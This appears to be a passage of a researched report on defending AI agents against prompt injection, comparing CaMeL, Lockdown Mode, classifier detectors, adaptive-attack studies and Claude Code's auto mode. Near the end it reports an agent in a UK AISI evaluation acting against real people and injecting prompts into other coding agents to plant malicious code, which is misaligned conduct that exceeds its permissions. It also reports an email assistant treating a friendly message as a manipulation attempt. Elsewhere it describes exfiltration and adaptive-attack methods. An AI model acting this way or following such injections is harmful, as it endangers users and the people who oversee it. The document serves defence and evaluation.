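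An instruction in the email can't add a step to the program. It could make the quarantined model return the wrong address, so the software checks the policy before sending. Willison's original design lacked that check. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and employees who see too many approval requests may start accepting all of them.

CaMeL's security reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *AgentSys* (2026) tested it with GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30% of harmless tasks, compared with 64% without a defence. *SecureClaw* (2026) reported a similar result, with none of 629 attacks succeeding and 29 of 97 harmless tasks completed. Both papers promote rival defences, so neither team had much reason to get the best out of CaMeL.

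Newer models lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent distributes among four specialist agents. Applying CaMeL to every agent cut the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers set no security policies, so these figures don't account for the work of writing policies and approving actions. One of the researchers works for AI Sequrity Company.

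The same study found a gap in CaMeL's protection. When one agent passes text to another, the second may treat it as an instruction from its user, even if the first had marked it as untrusted. An attack could therefore succeed even though CaMeL protected each agent separately. The researchers closed the gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. None of the 949 attacks then attempted against each of the five models succeeded, but the change lowered task success in the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

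### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a simpler restriction that ordinary users can switch on. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organizations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. The mode limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode, deep research and file downloads, among other features. An injected instruction then has fewer ways to send data out, even if the model follows it.

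Lockdown Mode disables much of what makes ChatGPT an agent. OpenAI says most users don't need it and recommends it for people at higher risk, such as executives. On its help page, *Lockdown Mode*, OpenAI warns that the mode doesn't guarantee protection against data theft, partly because apps an organization leaves connected can still send data out. The mode also doesn't stop an injection from causing a wrong answer or change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Willison praised it because it removes one part of the trifecta without relying on a model's judgment. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief.

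### Holes in deterministic controls

Vendors can point out that ordinary software fails too. Anthropic acknowledges that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", but it reports that many of its most surprising security failures came from containment, the limits it places on what agents can reach.

Researchers got around limits on web access in two Claude products in 2026. In January, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) described how a security firm had bypassed a list of approved internet domains. The list included one of Anthropic's own services, through which an attacker could receive a user's files. In July, *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reported a flaw in the rules on which web pages Claude's chat product could open. A researcher, Ayush Paul, had used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer.

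The skeptics reply that engineers can find and close a hole like this. Anthropic ended the July problem by removing Claude's ability to follow links from pages it had fetched. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic addressed the January flaw by adding a checkpoint that accepts only credentials issued for the user's own session. An attacker can't get past that check by rewording a message. By contrast, when a detector misses an attack, its maker can retrain it on that example but can't be sure it will catch the next variation.

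Fixing one flaw doesn't prove that there are no others, and attacks through a remaining flaw may work every time until defenders find it. The January flaw came from an approved domain that offered more functions than the rule's designers had allowed for. A company that relies on a list of approved domains has to check everything an agent can do at each one, and check again when the services there change.

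## What tests and deployments show

Vendors and skeptics disagree on two factual questions. The first is whether a detector's score on a static test, which uses a fixed list of attacks, predicts how well it will do against an attacker who adapts. The second is whether a defence that depends on a model's judgment can become good enough to protect something like the email assistant.

### Scores on fixed lists

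A detector's score on one fixed test set poorly predicts even its score on another. Protect AI's open model did much worse in Alice's benchmark than in Protect AI's own evaluation. Fomin, who works for Zenity, another security vendor, found in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) that the model caught only 8% of indirect injections.

Fomin's explanation is that detectors partly learn to recognise where an example came from. Researchers usually pool several public collections, train on part of each and test on the rest. If one collection contains only harmless office email and another only attacks, a detector can score well by learning what each collection looks like. To measure the effect, Fomin trained detectors on all the collections except one and tested them on that one. For detectors built on one of Meta's Llama models, the chance of scoring a random attack higher than a random harmless input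 fell from 99.6% to 91.2%, so wrong rankings became about 20 times as common.

Fomin also used a small Llama model as a judge, with four different sets of instructions. The model caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on the instructions. With the set that produced the 93% rate, it also flagged 91% of the harmless emails in one collection, which would make an email assistant useless.

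False positive rates are just as unstable. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector that scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a standard measure combining detection with precision. It then flagged about a third of the harmless prompts on security topics taken from public sources. Adding suspicious-looking harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false positives on similar examples, but not on the public prompts. Shire and Kim chose the public prompts to be difficult, so most companies would see fewer false positives.

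Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom works for a vendor, compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.6% of injections but flagged 14.4% of harmless inputs, while Lakera and Check Point advertise a false positive rate below 0.5%. The researchers list the product under its default setting, which Lakera considers too strict for most production use. PIGuard, a small open classifier, caught 92.1% of injections and flagged 0.3% of harmless inputs. Both results come from two public datasets, which developers could have used for training.

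Buyers can't always check such figures on their own traffic, because privacy rules may forbid reading it. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026), a Microsoft study of this problem, tested three open guardrails on 13 datasets of harmful content, jailbreaks and injections. On average, the guardrails missed 46% to 59% of what they should have flagged. A second model that predicted their mistakes helped, but its accuracy varied sharply between datasets.

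### Attackers who adapt

The attackers in these tests could not respond to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025; USENIX Security 2026) tested 12 defences, including four detectors, against attackers who could. The automated attacker had a large computing budget and used each detector's verdict and confidence score to revise its text. More than 500 people, who had less information, also attacked the defences in an online contest. They beat every detector and produced 123 successful injections even under the strictest setting.

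The table below compares the automated attacker's results with static results. The static figures for PIGuard and Lakera Guard come from Waibl and colleagues. Those for the Protect AI and Meta models come from Fomin, who counted only indirect injections.

| Detector | Attacks detected, static test | False positives, static test | Attack success, adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 92.1% | 0.3% | 71% |
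| Meta Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | above 90% |
| Protect AI's open model | 8% | 4.2% | above 90% |
| Google Model Armor | no figure | no figure | above 90% |
| Lakera Guard | 95.6% | 14.4% | not tested |

PIGuard did best in the adaptive test and also had a good static score, so static tests may still help a buyer choose between detectors. But 92.1% would have been a very poor forecast of performance against a determined attacker. Other types of defence also did much worse against adaptive attacks. One model trained to resist injections let through 2% of a fixed list of attacks, but the adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time.

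The attacker in these tests could revise each attack many times, so the rates don't mean that nine in ten hostile emails would succeed. A stranger emailing the assistant would not normally see the detector's scores, though anyone can practise on a free classifier. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They tested Protect AI's open model, but not the product that Palo Alto Networks sells or any product from Lakera or HiddenLayer. They did test a commercial service, Model Armor. Five of the 14 authors also helped create CaMeL, which was not among the 12 defences tested.

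The researchers concede that detectors are easy to deploy and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, which makes them "useful—but limited". The more careful vendors promise little more than that. Researchers and vendors disagree more about layering, because the attacks still worked when the researchers combined several detectors.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026), a smaller study, helps separate the effect of learning from that of repetition. Three language models attacked one another in 21 scenarios. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept a memory of what had failed, while the defender started each round with no memory of earlier ones.

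| Defending model | Attacks successful in round 1 | Attacks successful within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Repetition alone could explain much of this rise. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 14% of the time, close to Gemini's 16.8%. The researchers therefore ran a control on three scenarios, giving every attacker 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none.

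Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks, which worked again 67% of the time against the same model but only 12% of the time against the other two. Testing a model with a fixed list of attacks collected from another can therefore make it look safe when a fresh attack would succeed. The models they attacked had no tools or detectors, so the study provides no direct evidence about commercial products.

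*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a longer test, in which an automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine defence setups, refining its approach over hundreds of rounds and more than 20,000 attacks. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In 15,000 attacks, no secrets leaked past a check in ordinary code that examined each answer before delivery. That is good evidence for deterministic controls, but software can look for a secret such as a password more easily than for an employee's private mail, which has no fixed wording.

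Deterministic controls also need adaptive tests. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing CaMeL and similar systems against an attacker who knows their security policies. As of June 2026, it was not known whether such systems would withstand a strong attack of this kind.

### Auto mode in Claude Code

The best evidence for a defence based on a model's judgment comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve many of its actions, but in auto mode a classifier reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive or send data to the wrong place. Separate detectors scan what the tools return and warn the model about suspected injections. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced in October that it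 would extend the change to most Claude apps.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester was asked to approve a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

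The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also gives no false positive rate for the classifier. Still, the comparison matters because human approval is the usual alternative, and CaMeL's policies and OpenAI's checks on outgoing data sometimes rely on it too.

A dangerous command can come from the agent's own mistake, with no attacker involved. Inside Anthropic, for example, auto mode stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public site after an upload failed. To test deliberate attacks, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate across the shared and withheld attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half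 of the withheld attacks that the old one had missed, so it had learned something more general than the shared examples.

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test indirect injections. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. A successful attack could have led to stolen data or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

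### What zero in 720 supports

A result of zero doesn't prove that the true success rate is zero. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate consistent with the result is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

With n = 720, p is about 0.4%. But the ten runs of a scenario use the same attack, so they will tend to succeed or fail together. If only the scenarios are independent, n is 72 and p is about 4%. An attacker would need about 170 attempts for an even chance of success at a rate of 0.4%, but only 17 at 4%.

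Neither limit applies to new kinds of attack, because the calculation assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. The 72 scenarios used attacks optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and nobody adapted them to auto mode. Jain and colleagues found that attacks often fail when used on a different model. The test was therefore closer to a strong static test than to the one that broke Protect AI's model.

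Later in August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way past auto mode. Willison later agreed that it was not a classic prompt injection. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that each version of the attack worked in three or four runs out of five, so its true success rate is very uncertain. Even so, these successes show that the zero result did not cover every way of attacking the agent.

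Willison had already responded to Anthropic's figures, accepting that auto mode was better than asking people to approve each action but pointing out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, had joked that Anthropic should have called its post "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison said he would love to believe that, but wanted more independent confirmation. After Rehberger's report, he concluded that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can reach.

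Anthropic says that auto mode relies on classifiers and so "does not eliminate risk", and it still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own study suggests that users will review changes badly if they have to do it often.

### The email challenge

Fernando Irarrázaval's challenge, described earlier, is the public test most similar to the email assistant case. If a model with about 15 lines of written rules can withstand some 6,000 attempts, a separate detector may have few attacks left to catch.

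The attackers got little feedback, however. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, reported after the first 4,000 emails that most attempts were one-shot. The assistant didn't answer every message, and most of its replies were a single line, so people learned little from their failures. Irarrázaval considered a patient attacker with 20 exchanges more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

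The assistant also had more reason for suspicion than it would in a real attack. A real attacker's email would arrive among ordinary mail, without hundreds of clumsy attempts before it. After a few hundred attacks, the assistant began skipping messages it considered probable injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it noted in its memory that the volume suggested a security exercise. Such memory can help a defender considerably. In one experiment by Jain and colleagues, letting the defending model remember earlier rounds cut attack success from 57% to 31%.

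The challenge didn't measure the downside of making an assistant suspicious. When someone congratulated the assistant on its popularity, it replied that this might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for secrets. An employer would not keep an assistant that treated customers this way.

Willison was surprised that nobody succeeded, but still wouldn't recommend a production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. The longer contest over secrets supports this caution, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 eventually revealed all its secrets. That contest used a different model, so better access may not be the only reason attackers did better.

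### What a detector adds when the model resists

The Trajectory Labs test is the most direct comparison because it used the same attacks with and without a reviewer. On average, 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models without a reviewer, and none succeeded with auto mode. The starting rate was so low that there was little room to show an improvement.

Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it ran with full access in Codex, and 5.83% of the time when OpenAI's automatic reviewer checked its actions. The reviewer cut the success rate by about two thirds, but attacks still succeeded more often against GPT-5.6 Sol with a reviewer than against Claude without one. Anthropic, which paid for the test and published it, notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its reviewer. The test also left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions.

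A company using a weaker model may therefore gain more from switching models than from buying a detector. If it can't switch, a detector could remove a large share of the risk. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, found an even larger effect. Attacks succeeded about 74% of the time against an undefended model and 3% of the time when a separate guard model screened them. Five of the six other safeguards made no clear difference. The attacker started with attacks on the undefended model and then searched further, though on a much smaller scale than a determined attacker could. The guard model was also far larger than the classifiers that Nasr and colleagues broke.

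If a model already resists most injections, a detector helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the model misses. In the experiment with misleading data described earlier, Meta's detector flagged none of the attacks that the model was worst at resisting. Checking an agent's actions may work better against such attacks than reading incoming text, but Anthropic's auto mode does both, and the company doesn't report how much each contributes.

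### Attacks outside the laboratory

The programme for a June workshop (Stanford, 2026) lists a talk by Beliz Kaleli of Palo Alto Networks on prompt injections observed on live web pages. Such observations show that people are trying the attack, but calculating a detection rate would also require counting the attacks that nobody noticed.

In July, Håkon Måløy demonstrated an injection that could spread from one Word document to another through Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix before he published, but Willison reported that no mitigation covered the full class of attack.

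The attacker may also be an AI agent. In late July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. One of them, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, aimed a prompt injection at other coding agents while trying to get malicious code into an open-source project. The institute knows of no real-world harm from these attempts. An agent like this can keep revising an attack for hours, as the automated attackers did in the adaptive tests.
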